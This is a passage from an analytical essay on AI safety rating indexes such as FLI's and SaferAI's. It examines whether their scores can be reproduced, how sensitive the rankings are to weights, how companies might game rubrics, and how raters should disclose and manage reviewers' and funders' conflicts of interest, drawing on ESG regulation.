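A reader who thinks that Anthropic deserved 50% for its justifications can therefore work out what the disagreement is worth:

(50% − 10%) × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 2 percentage points overall

Readers can check whether Anthropic deserved its score by regrading it themselves, since SaferAI publishes the passages and reasoning they need. SaferAI also states that discretionary wording such as "may consider" scores lower than a firm commitment, a rule some readers will dispute. A reader who thinks cautious wording is simply more honest can find the affected scores and change them.

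The transparency index needs even less arithmetic, because its overall score is a sum of points. Wan and colleagues define each of the 100 indicators with a name, a short definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a satisfactory disclosure, and they keep the full specifications on GitHub. Adding up points still gives topics different weights, depending on how many indicators each has. Twelve indicators concern how a company acquires its data and three concern accountability, so data acquisition counts four times as much.

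An outsider can regrade FLI's evidence but cannot recalculate its scores. FLI publishes the complete grading sheets that its reviewers received, about 85 pages, along with the companies' survey answers. Anyone with a few days could grade all nine companies from the same material, which is more than most of the ESG raters in IOSCO's report seem to have offered. However, someone who did so and gave Meta a C in governance, where the panel gave it a D+, could not tell whether any of the reviewers had also given it a C.

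| Rater | Understand the method | Recalculate the score | Regrade the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLI | mostly; no rule for weighing indicators within a domain | no; only letters for the domains | yes, from the grading sheets |
| SaferAI | yes | yes | yes, from quoted passages and reasons |
| Transparency index | yes | yes, by adding points | yes, from indicator notes and companies' disclosures |

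IOSCO suggests offering ratings in a machine-readable form, but FLI publishes its tables in a long PDF, where text from one column easily runs into the next. A spreadsheet would take FLI almost no work to provide and would save every outside checker hours of copying.

### How much six letters reveal

FLI's Summer 2026 results show what a reader loses without numbers for the domains. If the apparent cut-off rule for overall grades also applies to the domains, a C+ there covers everything from 2.3 to just under 2.7. Anthropic received a C+, two B-s, a D+, a B and a B+. Its overall score must then lie between these two figures:

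lowest: (2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 2.55

highest: just under (2.7 + 3.0 + 3.0 + 1.7 + 3.3 + 3.7) ÷ 6 = 2.90

The same calculation for every company gives these ranges:

| Rated firm | Range implied by the six letters | Published score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.55 to 2.90 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 to 2.45 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 to 2.27 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.05 to 1.47 | 1.32 |
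| Z.ai | 0.57 to 1.07 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 to 1.12 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.45 to 0.95 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.23 to 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | 0.12 to 0.75 | 0.33 |

All nine published scores fall inside their ranges, which supports this reading of the letters. FLI cannot have rounded domain scores to the nearest letter instead, because Z.ai's score would then be at most 0.82, which is lower than its published score.

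The letter grades show that Anthropic came first, since its lowest possible score is above OpenAI's highest. They don't show whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind ranked higher, because the two companies' possible scores overlap between 2.10 and 2.27. The ranges for the bottom five companies all overlap with one another, so readers can't be certain of their order from the letter grades alone.

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are the strangest pair. They have the same letter grade in five domains, and Alibaba Cloud has the better grade in governance, a D- against an F, yet Z.ai has the higher overall score, 0.88 against 0.87. This need not be a mistake. If Alibaba Cloud scored 0.75 in governance and Z.ai 0.60, for example, Z.ai would need to lead by a total of only about 0.21 across the other five domains, and the letter bands are wide enough to allow that. But a reader who sees only the letters can't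 rule out an error.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) clearly has numeric domain scores and seems to use them in its text. It writes that Anthropic leads five domains and that OpenAI leads Risk Assessment, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have a C+ in Risk Assessment, and Anthropic and OpenAI both have a D+ in Existential Safety. Publishing the scores would show how one company can lead others with the same letter grade. It would also help with slips such as FLI's statement that no company exceeds a C- in Existential Safety. The highest grade in its table is a D+, so the statement is literally true but suggests that some company got a C-.

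FLI could also show how much the reviewers agreed by publishing the number of reviewers in each domain and the spread of their grades. Three reviewers who all give a company a C produce an average of 2.0, and so do three who give it a B+, a C- and a D. FLI would publish a C in both cases, even though the second group disagreed widely about the company.

An F can hide even more, because it covers every score from 0 to just under 0.7. Z.ai's overall score implies domain scores that add up to about 5.28. The three domains it passed account for less than 4.3 of this, so the three it failed must add up to at least 0.95, even after allowing for rounding. Each failed domain scored below 0.7, so at least two of them scored above zero, which means that some reviewer gave Z.ai a passing grade in each of those two. The published table doesn't show this. The scores, reviewer counts, and highest and lowest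 grades for nine companies and six domains would fit on one page.

### Would the ranking survive other weights?

Nobody can prove that a set of weights is correct. A rater can, however, find out whether its ranking depends on them. The OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recommend this kind of test in their *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a standard guide for anyone who combines many measurements into one index. A simple version has three steps:

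1. List the choices that a reasonable person could have made differently, such as the weights, the indicators included and the rule for averaging.
2. Recalculate the scores under many combinations of these choices.
3. Report the range of ranks each company can hold, and which companies change places.

SaferAI publishes enough for outsiders to test how the weights affect the ranking. Stelling and colleagues give equal weight to risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and risk governance. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% on these, and OpenAI scored 32%, 28%, 38% and 35%. Anthropic therefore leads overall by 34% to 33%, mainly because of its governance score. If governance counted for 15% instead of 25%, and the other three dimensions shared the rest equally, OpenAI would lead by 33.0% to 32.3%.

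If the four weights are drawn at random, with every combination equally likely, Anthropic beats OpenAI in about 57% of draws. Meta beats Google DeepMind, which SaferAI places one point below it, in about 70%. Some random weightings are unreasonable, but both pairs can also change places when every weight is between 15% and 35%. OpenAI outscores Google DeepMind on all four dimensions, so no weighting can reverse their order. SaferAI would describe its own data better by reporting that Anthropic and OpenAI share first place than by ranking one above the other.

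First place in FLI's index is harder to change by reweighting the domains. Anthropic has a higher letter grade than OpenAI in four domains, and FLI also puts it ahead in Existential Safety. OpenAI leads only in Risk Assessment, by less than 0.4. Risk Assessment currently counts for a sixth of the overall score. Based on the two published overall scores, it would have to count for at least about 57% before OpenAI could overtake Anthropic, assuming the other five domains shared the rest equally.

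Lower in the ranking, Meta beats Z.ai by 1.32 to 0.88, but Z.ai has a C- for Current Harms and Meta a D-. A reader who cares mostly about current harms might prefer Z.ai. The Current Harms domain would need a weight somewhere between 37% and 49% to reverse the order, and a reader cannot narrow that range without the missing domain scores.

The rule for combining grades can matter as much as the weights. Because FLI takes a mean, Anthropic's B+ for sharing information offsets its D+ for existential safety. If FLI used each company's lowest domain grade instead, Anthropic and OpenAI would get a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F. That rule is defensible because publishing a system prompt does nothing to contain a dangerous model, but it would ignore any progress outside the weakest domain. A rater should at least tell its readers that it made a choice about how to combine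 grades.

None of these tests shows whether the grades track safety. IOSCO suggests that ESG raters regularly publish an evaluation of their methods against the ratings they have produced. An AI safety rater could do this by checking its old grades against later events, for example whether companies with good governance grades later faced complaints of retaliation. Nine companies and four editions are far too few for statistics, but FLI could list the cases that its grades missed.

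### Why raters disagree

The best-known study of rating disagreement comes from ESG. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six large raters, whose scores for the same companies had an average correlation of only 0.54. They sorted the raters' indicators into a common set of categories and then divided the disagreement into three parts:

| Source of disagreement | What it means | Share |
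| --- | --- | --- |
| Measurement | raters assess the same category with different indicators | 56% |
| Scope | raters include different categories | 38% |
| Weights | raters attach different importance to the categories | 6% |

They also found a "rater effect": a rater that thinks well of a company overall tends to score it well in separate categories too.

If AI safety ratings behave like ESG ratings, publishing the weights will explain very little of the disagreement between raters. In that case, a rater with time to publish only one thing should choose its indicator scores and the evidence for them. The comparison is loose because AI safety raters seem to differ in scope more than ESG raters do, with one covering only disclosure and another only frameworks.

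Stelling and colleagues attribute Meta's lead over Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings to scope. FLI's Safety Frameworks domain allows a partial check of that explanation, because it uses SaferAI's indicators on the same type of document. FLI's reviewers gave Google DeepMind a C there and Meta a C-, the opposite of SaferAI's order, so scope probably isn't the whole explanation. The companies may have changed their frameworks between the two assessments, or FLI's reviewers may have read the same passages differently or cared about different indicators. An outsider cannot tell which, because the reviewers give one letter for the domain and no scores for its four indicators. For the same reason, nobody could repeat the ESG study on FLI's index.

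FLI's reviewers might also be subject to a rater effect. They know which company they are grading, so a reviewer who distrusts xAI over its chatbot's images could mark down its governance as well. FLI could check its own records to see whether reviewers who are unusually harsh on a company in one domain are also harsh on it in the others.

### Gaming, judgement and pressure

The most practical objection to a detailed public rubric is that companies will write their documents to fit it. Stelling and colleagues share this worry, and their method is vulnerable to such gaming because they check whether a framework describes a process without judging whether the process is any good. A company could earn the score for clear capability thresholds while setting them too high to catch a dangerous model.

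How much harm this does depends on the indicator. The transparency index used the same 100 published indicators in 2023 and 2024, and the average score rose from 37 to 58. According to Wan and colleagues, much of the increase came from companies disclosing previously unpublished information, on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Companies that wanted a better score had to disclose more, which was the purpose of the index. But a company can write a paragraph about red-teaming (testing a model by attacking it) without doing any more red-teaming.

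Keeping the rubric secret would not solve this. FLI already publishes its indicators, and a large company with a policy team can guess which ones matter. Raters would do better to replace indicators that reward promises with ones that require evidence of practice. A rater that is still worried could publish its criteria in advance but withhold the exact weights until it releases the results. Companies would then know what it will assess, but not which criteria would raise their scores most for the least effort.

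A related objection is that fixed rubrics suppress expert judgement. The objection has some merit, and FLI leaves the weights within a domain open for this reason. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposes grades in six tiers but acknowledges that many criteria are hard to measure objectively, that graders must make judgement calls, that the tiers are hard to tell apart, and that the rubric weighs all criteria equally although they probably differ in importance.

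Rubrics can also make judgement look like measurement. Stelling and colleagues admit that the line between a score of 25% and 50% on a criterion is not always sharp. If their 65 criteria were weighted equally, moving three of them from 25% to 50% would add 1.15 points to a company's overall score, which is more than Meta's lead over Google DeepMind.

But a rater can disclose how its reviewers reached their grades without fixing the weights in advance. FLI could let reviewers weigh the indicators however they like, ask them to name the two that most affected each grade, and publish how many reviewers named each one. Readers might learn, for example, that four reviewers marked a company down for its military work and none named watermarking. This would add a little paperwork for the reviewers.

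The objection about pressure on reviewers is stronger. FLI names its seven reviewers but keeps their individual grades confidential. Most of them work in a field where AI companies fund research, provide access to models and hire graduates. A professor whose grades will be public may be tempted to give a D instead of an F. Publicity can also lead a reviewer to grade more harshly to look tough in front of colleagues.

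ESG raters raised a similar concern about their analysts. In ESMA's *Final Report on Technical Standards* (2025), four respondents object to a draft rule that would have required raters applying for authorisation to supply their analysts' names, roles and types of contract. ESMA dropped the requirement and now asks applicants to describe the number, training and experience of their staff. The details would have gone to the regulator, so the raters were resisting even a fairly private disclosure.

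The European Union requires a fully authorised rater to record which analysts worked on each rating and who approved it (Annex II). The rater must also keep its records for at least five years, in a form that allows the rating to be replicated and fully understood (Article 18). FLI could adopt this rule. It would keep the grades on file with the graders' names, let an independent checker inspect them under a promise of confidentiality, and publish the grades without the names.

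Keeping reviewers anonymous takes care with a panel this small. If FLI called the same person "Reviewer 3" throughout, readers could match that pattern of grades to a panelist's public opinions or to the comments that FLI quotes. It would be safer to list the grades for each company and domain from highest to lowest, without reviewer labels. FLI should also continue to withhold who graded which domain, because a unanimous F would reveal each reviewer's grade if readers knew who took part.

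Numeric domain scores carry some of the same risk, because with two reviewers a score of 0.50 can only mean a D and an F. FLI would therefore lose little more confidentiality by also publishing the unlabelled grades. Where only one or two people graded a domain, it could publish the number of reviewers but withhold the grades, so readers would at least know how few opinions the score reflects.

One drawback of unlabelled grades is that outsiders could not remove one reviewer from the whole index to see whether the ranking changes, because they could not follow that person from company to company. FLI can run this test in a few minutes and should publish the result. Readers ought to know if OpenAI and Google DeepMind change places when one of the seven reviewers is removed, though they don't need to know which one.

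SaferAI would need a different remedy. One researcher first scored three of the dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed everything, and the team revised the scores until few disagreements remained. This made the final scores more consistent, but readers cannot see which criteria the researchers disagreed about. Publishing the scores from before and after the review would show where they disagreed, and it would not single anyone out because the whole team signs the paper.

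### How a reader can tell

A reader can judge whether a rater meets this duty by picking one company and trying a few things:

- Recalculate its overall score from the published numbers. If the answer is a range, the rater has left something out.
- Trace its lowest grade back to a passage, a test result or a stated absence of evidence.
- Find out what the company would have received if it had published nothing and ignored the rater's questions.
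- Look for the number of people who graded each domain and how far apart they were.
- Look for a test with other weights that names the companies that change places. A rater that reports only that its results are "robust" has not shown much.
- Compare the text with the table. Contradictions suggest that nobody outside the team checked the figures before publication.
- Read the limitations and look for one specific enough to change a grade.

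## Disclosing and managing conflicts of interest

Readers can recalculate every score in a rating and still not know whether a reviewer owns shares in the top-rated company. Only the rater can find that out, by asking its reviewers. It then has to judge how serious each interest is and decide whether to disclose it, recuse the reviewer from grading that company, or forbid the interest altogether.

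IOSCO's third recommendation is a suggestion that raters adopt written policies to keep their decisions free from political and economic interference, and its fourth is that they identify conflicts of interest and then avoid, manage or disclose them. Most of the concrete measures concern money. Staff would avoid trading that conflicts with their ratings, their pay would not depend on revenue from the companies they rate, and the rater would disclose its business relationships with those companies. IOSCO also mentions potential business relationships. These matter for a non-profit that hopes for a grant from a developer, because it has a reason to rate that developer leniently before it receives any money.

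A reviewer with a grant from a company has a conflict of interest, which is not misconduct. The reviewer may grade the company fairly, or even too harshly to look independent. The rater can't tell which happened, and the reviewer may not know either, so the rules have to be based on the reviewer's circumstances.

### Which interests to list

The list should cover the organisation itself, its main funders, board, staff and outside reviewers, and any organisations that supply evidence. For example, FLI uses benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety in its Current Harms domain, and the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, became a safety adviser to xAI in 2023. xAI got an F in that domain, so the benchmarks probably didn't help it much, but the list should still include the tie.

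| Interest in a rated company | What to declare | Usual response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shares and options | company, rough size, whether a partner holds them | sell before joining, or stay off the panel |
| Past job | role, end date, shares kept, agreements still in force | recuse for at least a year |
| Hoped-for job | applications, interviews and offers | recuse from the start of talks |
| Research grant | amount, dates, share of the lab's budget | recuse if current or recent |
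| Paid advice | subject, dates, rough fee | forbid for the rater; recuse a reviewer |
| Model access | free credits, early access, conditions | disclose; recuse if the person's research depends on it |
| Personal tie | type of relationship, without names | recuse for partners and close family |
| Advocacy | campaigns, bills and lawsuits, on either side | disclose; recuse if the person leads the campaign or is in the lawsuit |

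Reviewers who once worked for an AI company may still have legal obligations to it, as well as loyalty or resentment. In its answers to FLI's survey, OpenAI reported that some current and former employees have mutual non-disparagement agreements with the company. A reviewer bound by one could not freely explain a bad grade for OpenAI, so the rater should recuse them from grading it, however long ago they left.

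Model access is easy to overlook as a conflict of interest because no money changes hands. OpenAI told FLI that it gives outside evaluators free credits as needed and that neither side considers them a financial incentive. That view is reasonable when the evaluator spends the credits on the evaluation. But a university lab whose next three papers depend on early access to a company's models has a lot to lose if its evaluation offends the company.

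Advocacy can bias a reviewer's grade for or against a company. A reviewer may have campaigned with the company for a bill, or spent two years fighting the company over it. A company that gets an F from a reviewer who is suing it has a fair complaint, though raters tend to worry about reviewers who are too close to industry.

### Judging how serious an interest is

Recital 40 of the European Union's ESG Ratings Regulation provides a good general test, which is whether an objective, reasonable and informed third party, taking the safeguards into account, would conclude that a person's independence is compromised. An informed third party would know the size of a grant and what the rater did about it, so the rater doesn't have to satisfy the most suspicious observer.

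The recital names four kinds of threat:

- Self-review: grading a safety framework that one helped to write.
- Self-interest: owning shares, or wanting a job.
- Advocacy: having taken a public side for or against the company.
- Familiarity: grading a team led by a close friend or former student.

The Regulation replaces this judgement with fixed thresholds in the most common cases. These thresholds bind fully authorised ESG raters, but not small raters under the light regime or exempt non-profits. An AI safety rater could still copy them into a one-page policy.

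| Situation | EU rule |
| --- | --- |
| The rater wants to sell consulting to companies or investors | forbidden (Article 16) |
| An analyst owns shares in a company | may not grade it or influence its grade (Article 17) |
| An analyst wants to trade shares in a company they grade | forbidden; senior managers may not trade shares in any rated company (Article 17) |
| An analyst had a job or business tie with the company in the last year | may not grade it if the tie causes a conflict or people might generally think so (Article 17) |
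| An analyst wants a senior management post at a company they graded | must wait nine months after the rating (Article 17) |
| An analyst leaves and joins a company they graded within a year | the rater must review their relevant work from the year before they left (Article 17) |

The rules on shares exempt diversified funds. Without that exemption the rules would be unworkable, because Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba are listed companies, and anyone with an ordinary pension fund may own a little of each.

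The thresholds work best together. An engineer who left Anthropic three years ago passes the employment test, but if she kept her shares, she cannot grade the company. The ban on trading also means that a new reviewer must sell any such shares before joining the panel.

Under the nine-month bar, a reviewer who graded OpenAI for FLI in July 2026 could become a senior manager there in April 2027. But FLI publishes twice a year, and grading OpenAI again in a winter edition would restart the nine months, so regular panelists would have to leave the panel well before taking such a post. The bar doesn't cover ordinary research jobs, which are probably the more common temptation for academics in this field. An AI safety rater should at least require reviewers to report job talks with any rated company as soon as those talks begin.

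Articles 25 and 26 require an ESG rating organisation to have policies for finding and managing conflicts, review its operations for new ones at least once a year, and have management approve each rating before distribution. It may not pay or evaluate its analysts in a way that creates conflicts. It must also report every existing or potential conflict to ESMA, which can order the organisation to end a relationship or stop issuing ratings.

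Annex III requires much less disclosure to the public, covering only the main risks of conflicts, the steps taken to reduce them, and the rater's ownership and business model. Disclosing less to the public makes sense when a regulator reads the full list. AI safety raters have no regulator, so if they adopted only the public disclosures, nobody outside the organisation would see the rest.

### Why disclosure isn't enough

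The best-known evidence against relying on disclosure comes from an experiment in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005). Students estimated how much money was in jars of coins. They saw the jars briefly from a distance and received advice from other students who had examined them closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others earned more when it was high. The researchers disclosed the second incentive to some of the estimators whose advisers had it.

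Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Those with an incentive to push estimates up suggested about $20 when the incentive was undisclosed and about $24 when it was disclosed. Estimators who knew about the incentive discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, and they earned less than those who didn't know. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers felt freer to exaggerate after giving a warning, and also did so to make up for the expected discount.

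The players in this game were students who didn't know each other and had no reputations at stake, whereas professors who put their names to a safety index have much more to lose. But the index's readers face much the same problem as the estimators. If a rater discloses that one of seven reviewers has a grant from Meta, readers can't tell from that whether to adjust Meta's D+ up or down, let alone by how much.

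Disclosure seems to work better when it comes early enough for people to avoid the conflict. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) found that advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict were more likely to turn it down if they would have to disclose it. This is a good reason to collect declarations before appointing reviewers, since candidates who know that their shares will be listed beside their names may sell them.

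Studies of ESG ratings suggest that commercial ties affect grades. Moody's and S&P, which companies pay for credit ratings, each bought an ESG rating business around 2019. *Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?* (Li, Lou and Zhang, 2024) compares the ESG ratings of Moody's and S&P's existing paying clients with those of other companies, before and after the purchases. Clients' ratings rose relative to other companies', and rose more where the business relationship was closer. The inflated ratings were also worse at predicting later ESG news, which makes it harder to argue that the raters had just learned something good about their clients.

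The before-and-after comparison makes this fairly strong evidence that the ties caused the change. It is weaker evidence about AI safety raters, because they have no paying clients among the companies they grade. The closest equivalent would be a rater that takes grants or consulting fees from developers. The safest policy is to follow the EU's approach and not take such money.

### Recusal has side effects

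Recusing a reviewer from one company can change that company's grade. Suppose three reviewers grade a domain. Two give every company a B (3.0) and a stricter one gives every company a C (2.0), so each company scores 2.67. If the strict reviewer is recused from one company, that company scores 3.0 instead, which adds about 0.06 to its overall score. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02, so recusing one strict reviewer could have raised it to a C+. A rater can check this by recalculating the domain with only the reviewers who graded every company. If any grade or the ranking changes, the rater should publish both results.

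Recusal also does little to address share ownership when the rater publishes a ranking. A reviewer who owns stock in Anthropic and grades only its eight competitors can still help Anthropic by marking OpenAI down. The EU rule doesn't prevent this because it covers ties to the rated company and its related companies, but not to its competitors. In an index of nine companies, a reviewer with a direct stake in any of them should sell it or leave the panel. Someone negotiating a job with one of them should probably sit out the whole edition too.

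A rater who used to work for a company, or whose grant from it has ended, no longer gains when its competitors do badly, so recusal from rating that company is usually enough.

### What a declaration should look like

A useful declaration gives amounts, dates and a decision for each item, and says "none" where there is nothing to declare, so that readers know the question was asked. The following example is for an invented reviewer, Dr Ines Halvorsen, an associate professor of computer science. She signed it on 2 May 2027, before receiving any evidence, and it covers her and her household for the previous two years.

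| Question | Declaration | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shares and options | None directly. Pension in a global index fund. | No action |
| Past jobs | Research scientist at Firm A until August 2025. Kept no shares. No agreement limits what she may say about the company. | Disclose |
| Job talks | None. Will report any within five days. | No action |
| Grants | €120,000 from Firm B for her lab, January 2025 to December 2026, about 15% of its budget. | Recused from Firm B |
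| Paid advice | One talk at Firm C in March 2026, for €1,500. | Disclose |
| Model access | Free credits from Firm C worth about $8,000, with no conditions on publication. | Disclose |
| Personal ties | A member of her household works at Firm D. | Recused from Firm D |
| Advocacy | Testified in 2026 for a bill that Firm A opposed. | Disclose |

The rater's operations manager, who does no grading, made the decisions. Dr Halvorsen's grades therefore count for seven of the nine companies. The published version does not name the person in her household or the domains she graded, which protects that person's privacy and keeps her grades confidential.

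Some of these decisions are debatable, but readers can see exactly which ones they disagree with. For example, a stricter rater might also recuse her from Firm C, which has paid her and gives her free credits.

### What FLI discloses about its reviewers

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says it chose its seven reviewers for their expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest". Its methodology doesn't define a conflict, explain how FLI looked for one or mention any recusals, and no declarations accompany the reviewers' biographies. The statement may well be true, but readers can't check it or tell whether FLI would count a grant, a friendship or involvement in a campaign as a conflict.

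The biographies mention interests that a declaration would cover. Robert Trager regularly advises industry leaders, who may or may not include people at the nine companies. David Krueger initiated the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk, and FLI's evidence for one of its indicators lists the Anthropic executives who signed it. Sneha Revanur leads Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation and co-sponsored SB 53, a California law that appears in FLI's evidence on companies' lobbying.

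None of this shows that a grade was wrong, and FLI doesn't reveal which reviewers graded which domains. An informed outsider would probably accept all three people on the panel, but might want Krueger and Revanur not to grade the Information Sharing domain, which contains both indicators.

FLI asks companies for more disclosure than it provides about itself. In question 17 of its survey, it asks whether a company commissioned independent organisations to test its latest model before release, defining "independent" as having no financial or governance ties to the company. In question 18, it asks about each named organisation's financial ties, governance ties and commercial dependency.

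The answers show why it helps to ask for details. OpenAI said it had no financial ties to the evaluator METR or to the US and UK government institutes. For Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio, it ruled out only governance ties. Google DeepMind replied that it pays its testers, checks their independence and never makes payment conditional on their conclusions, but it didn't describe its relationship with each tester.

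Meta's published response doesn't answer question 18, and its answer to question 17 includes Scale AI, a company in which Meta bought a 49% stake in 2025. Scale AI may have done excellent work, but it doesn't meet question 17's definition of independence. A company can call its testers independent when they aren't by the rater's own standard, and a rater could make the same mistake about its reviewers.

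FLI could answer question 18 about its own panel. Each of the seven reviewers would write a short entry on their financial ties, governance ties and dependency, with a line about advocacy, which would take perhaps half an hour.

### When a rater grades companies on its own projects

Two of the ten indicators in FLI's Information Sharing domain concern FLI's own activities. One is whether a company answered FLI's survey. The other is whether it endorsed the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

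The Future of Life Institute (FLI) launched that statement. Hardin (2026) announces it as FLI's initiative in an FLI press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, and Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also reports that FLI organised it. FLI's newsletter asked readers to sign and share it. The indicator's definition attributes the letter to "a broad coalition" and doesn't mention FLI, so a reviewer or reader who didn't already know of FLI's role would think it was grading companies on another group's petition.

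Z.ai is the only company whose chief executive signed. A few employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also signed, but none of those companies' leaders did. FLI found no signatures from the other five companies.

How much could this affect the results? If reviewers weighed the ten indicators equally, the two about FLI's own projects would count for a thirtieth of the overall score. Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the statement, while Alibaba Cloud did neither. Full credit on both indicators (4.0 each) would then add this much to Z.ai's overall score:

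(4.0 + 4.0) ÷ 10 ÷ 6 = about 0.13

Z.ai finished 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud. Reviewers may have given these indicators much less weight, and Alibaba Cloud may have made up the difference elsewhere, since both companies got a D in the domain. Still, nobody outside FLI can rule out that the two indicators decided which company came fifth.

FLI's lobbying overlaps with a third indicator, which covers companies' positions on AI regulation. In its *2024 Annual Report* (2026), FLI describes the EU's AI law as a milestone that it "helped shape through years of dedicated policy work". The index records that Meta lobbied to limit the law's safety rules and that Google DeepMind opposed some of them. A company has to advocate for stronger safety standards to earn an A in the domain, and messaging that undermines safety regulation points towards an F.

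Companies' lobbying is a legitimate subject for a safety rating, and FLI shouldn't have to ignore it because it takes policy positions of its own. But FLI is grading some companies on their opposition to policies it supports, and it should say so beside the indicator. It could also have reviewers with no role in those policy campaigns assess the lobbying evidence.

Grading companies on whether they signed the statement on superintelligence is harder to defend, because a company could take extreme risks seriously and still believe that a ban would be unenforceable or would let a less careful developer take the lead. FLI could report who signed without including it in the grade. It could do the same with survey participation, since a company's answers can already help its grade under other indicators. Under Annex III of the EU Regulation, an ESG rater that grades a company without being asked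 must disclose whether the company took part, which informs readers without giving the company a point for cooperating.

### Funders with shares in rated companies

Anthropic announced in 2021 that Jaan Tallinn had led its first funding round, which raised $124 million. Tallinn also co-founded FLI, whose index ranks Anthropic first. The Summer 2026 edition describes FLI as an "independent nonprofit organization", and its methodology does not mention FLI's funders or their shareholdings.

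Anthropic also came first with SaferAI and AI Lab Watch, so readers don't need a hidden motive to explain its position in FLI's ratings. FLI's outside reviewers set the grades, and their comments severely criticise Anthropic's military work. Tallinn's past investment in Anthropic doesn't prove that he still holds shares. A declaration should state whether he now has a role at FLI or gives it money, whether he still holds Anthropic shares and roughly how large the stake is, and whether he had any say over the indicators, the reviewers or the evidence.

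FLI's list should include ties to other companies too. Elon Musk, who later founded xAI, gave FLI $10 million for research grants in 2015. xAI got an F in the latest edition. These two cases don't show that FLI favours or punishes its benefactors.

This problem extends beyond FLI. Dustin Moskovitz invested in the same Anthropic round as Tallinn, and his fortune supports Coefficient Giving, one of the largest funders of AI safety work. If raters had to refuse money from anyone with a stake in a developer, some might close. Raters can instead publish a list of their large donors and those donors' known holdings in rated companies, and keep donors out of decisions about the method and the grades.

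The EU's rules on shares wouldn't be enough to cover donors, so a non-profit has to write its own rule for them. Article 17 covers people involved in ratings, and its rules on trading also cover senior managers. A donor in neither group would fall under Article 25 at most, and only if the rater or ESMA treated the donation as a relationship that could affect ratings.

### When the organisation wants something from those it grades

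The World Bank's Doing Business index ranked 190 economies by how easy their regulations made it to run a business. Governments cared about their rankings, and some reformed their laws to improve them. The Bank suspended the index in 2020 after finding irregularities in the data, and ended it in September 2021 after an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale.

WilmerHale found that China was about to fall to 85th place in the 2018 edition. Under pressure from the Bank's leadership, staff altered some of the data to raise China's score, and it came 78th, the same as the year before. The Bank was then negotiating a capital increase and needed China's support. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive at the time, disputed the findings about her role. She had since become head of the IMF, whose board kept her in office. The investigators also found improper changes to Saudi Arabia's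 data in the 2020 edition. The Bank was selling advisory services to governments it ranked, including Saudi Arabia's.

A form about the analysts' shares and past jobs would have missed all this, because the institution itself had the conflict. AI safety raters don't need capital from developers, but they do want other things, such as survey answers, access to staff, speakers for events and support for campaigns. A rater should therefore list what it is asking rated companies for.

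A rating organization should make it difficult to change grades quietly after reviewers submit them. Someone outside the leadership can keep the original grades and log every change, with the reason and the name of the person who asked for it. The log should also include attempts by rated companies to push for changes during fact-checking.

Before publication, FLI could send everyone who graded a domain the complete list of that domain's grades, with names removed to preserve confidentiality. Each reviewer could confirm that their own grades were on the list and that the average was right. If someone had altered a grade, the reviewer who gave it would notice.

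### Would strict rules leave anyone to do the grading?

AI safety is a small field, and many of its experts have worked for a developer, taken its money, used its models or argued with it in public. If a rater excluded all of them, it might be left with people who know too little to recognise a weak safety case. A blanket ban on every kind of tie, such as a rule excluding anyone who has ever received a grant from a developer, would therefore be foolish.

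The EU's thresholds are much narrower. They cover jobs and business relationships from the past year, allow diversified funds, and bar a person from a particular rating, not from the profession. Most academics could comply by selling any shares they hold directly in rated companies and waiting a few months after a grant ends.

Recusals also reduce reviewing capacity less than they seem to. Seven reviewers and nine companies make 63 possible pairs. If five of the reviewers each had to sit out one company, 58 pairs would remain, or 92%. The loss would matter more in a domain with only three reviewers, so a rater should recruit one or two extra reviewers for its smallest groups.

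Experts who can't grade because of a conflict of interest can still advise the panel. A former OpenAI researcher who owns shares could explain how a company tests for dangerous capabilities, as long as the rater discloses the briefing and lets someone with a different view respond. Some domains don't need AI specialists. An employment lawyer can judge a whistleblowing policy, and someone from aviation or nuclear safety can judge whether a framework gives anyone the power to stop a release.

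The objection is strongest for Existential Safety, where outsiders would struggle to assess research on controlling systems that don't exist yet, so a rater may have to accept reviewers with fairly close ties. It can publish the result with and without those reviewers' grades if enough other reviewers remain to keep individual grades confidential. Publishing both would also give readers the correction that the estimators in the coin experiment lacked.

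### Signs that a rater takes this seriously

A record of recusals is probably the best sign that a rater is managing conflicts of interest. If a panel of well-connected experts grades nine companies over several editions and nobody ever has to recuse themselves, the rater may not be asking hard enough questions about conflicts.

The declarations should be dated and easy to find from the grades. They should cover the reviewers, the funders and the rater's own campaigns, give amounts, and say "none" where there is nothing to declare. The rater should name whoever decides on recusals, and that person should not have assigned any grades they might want to defend. Old declarations should stay online, because if a reviewer joins a developer in 2028, readers may want to see what that reviewer declared in 2027.

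A general assurance that the reviewers are independent counts for very little. Almost every rater would give one, including those that have never checked.

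## Letting rated firms check facts, reply and obtain corrections

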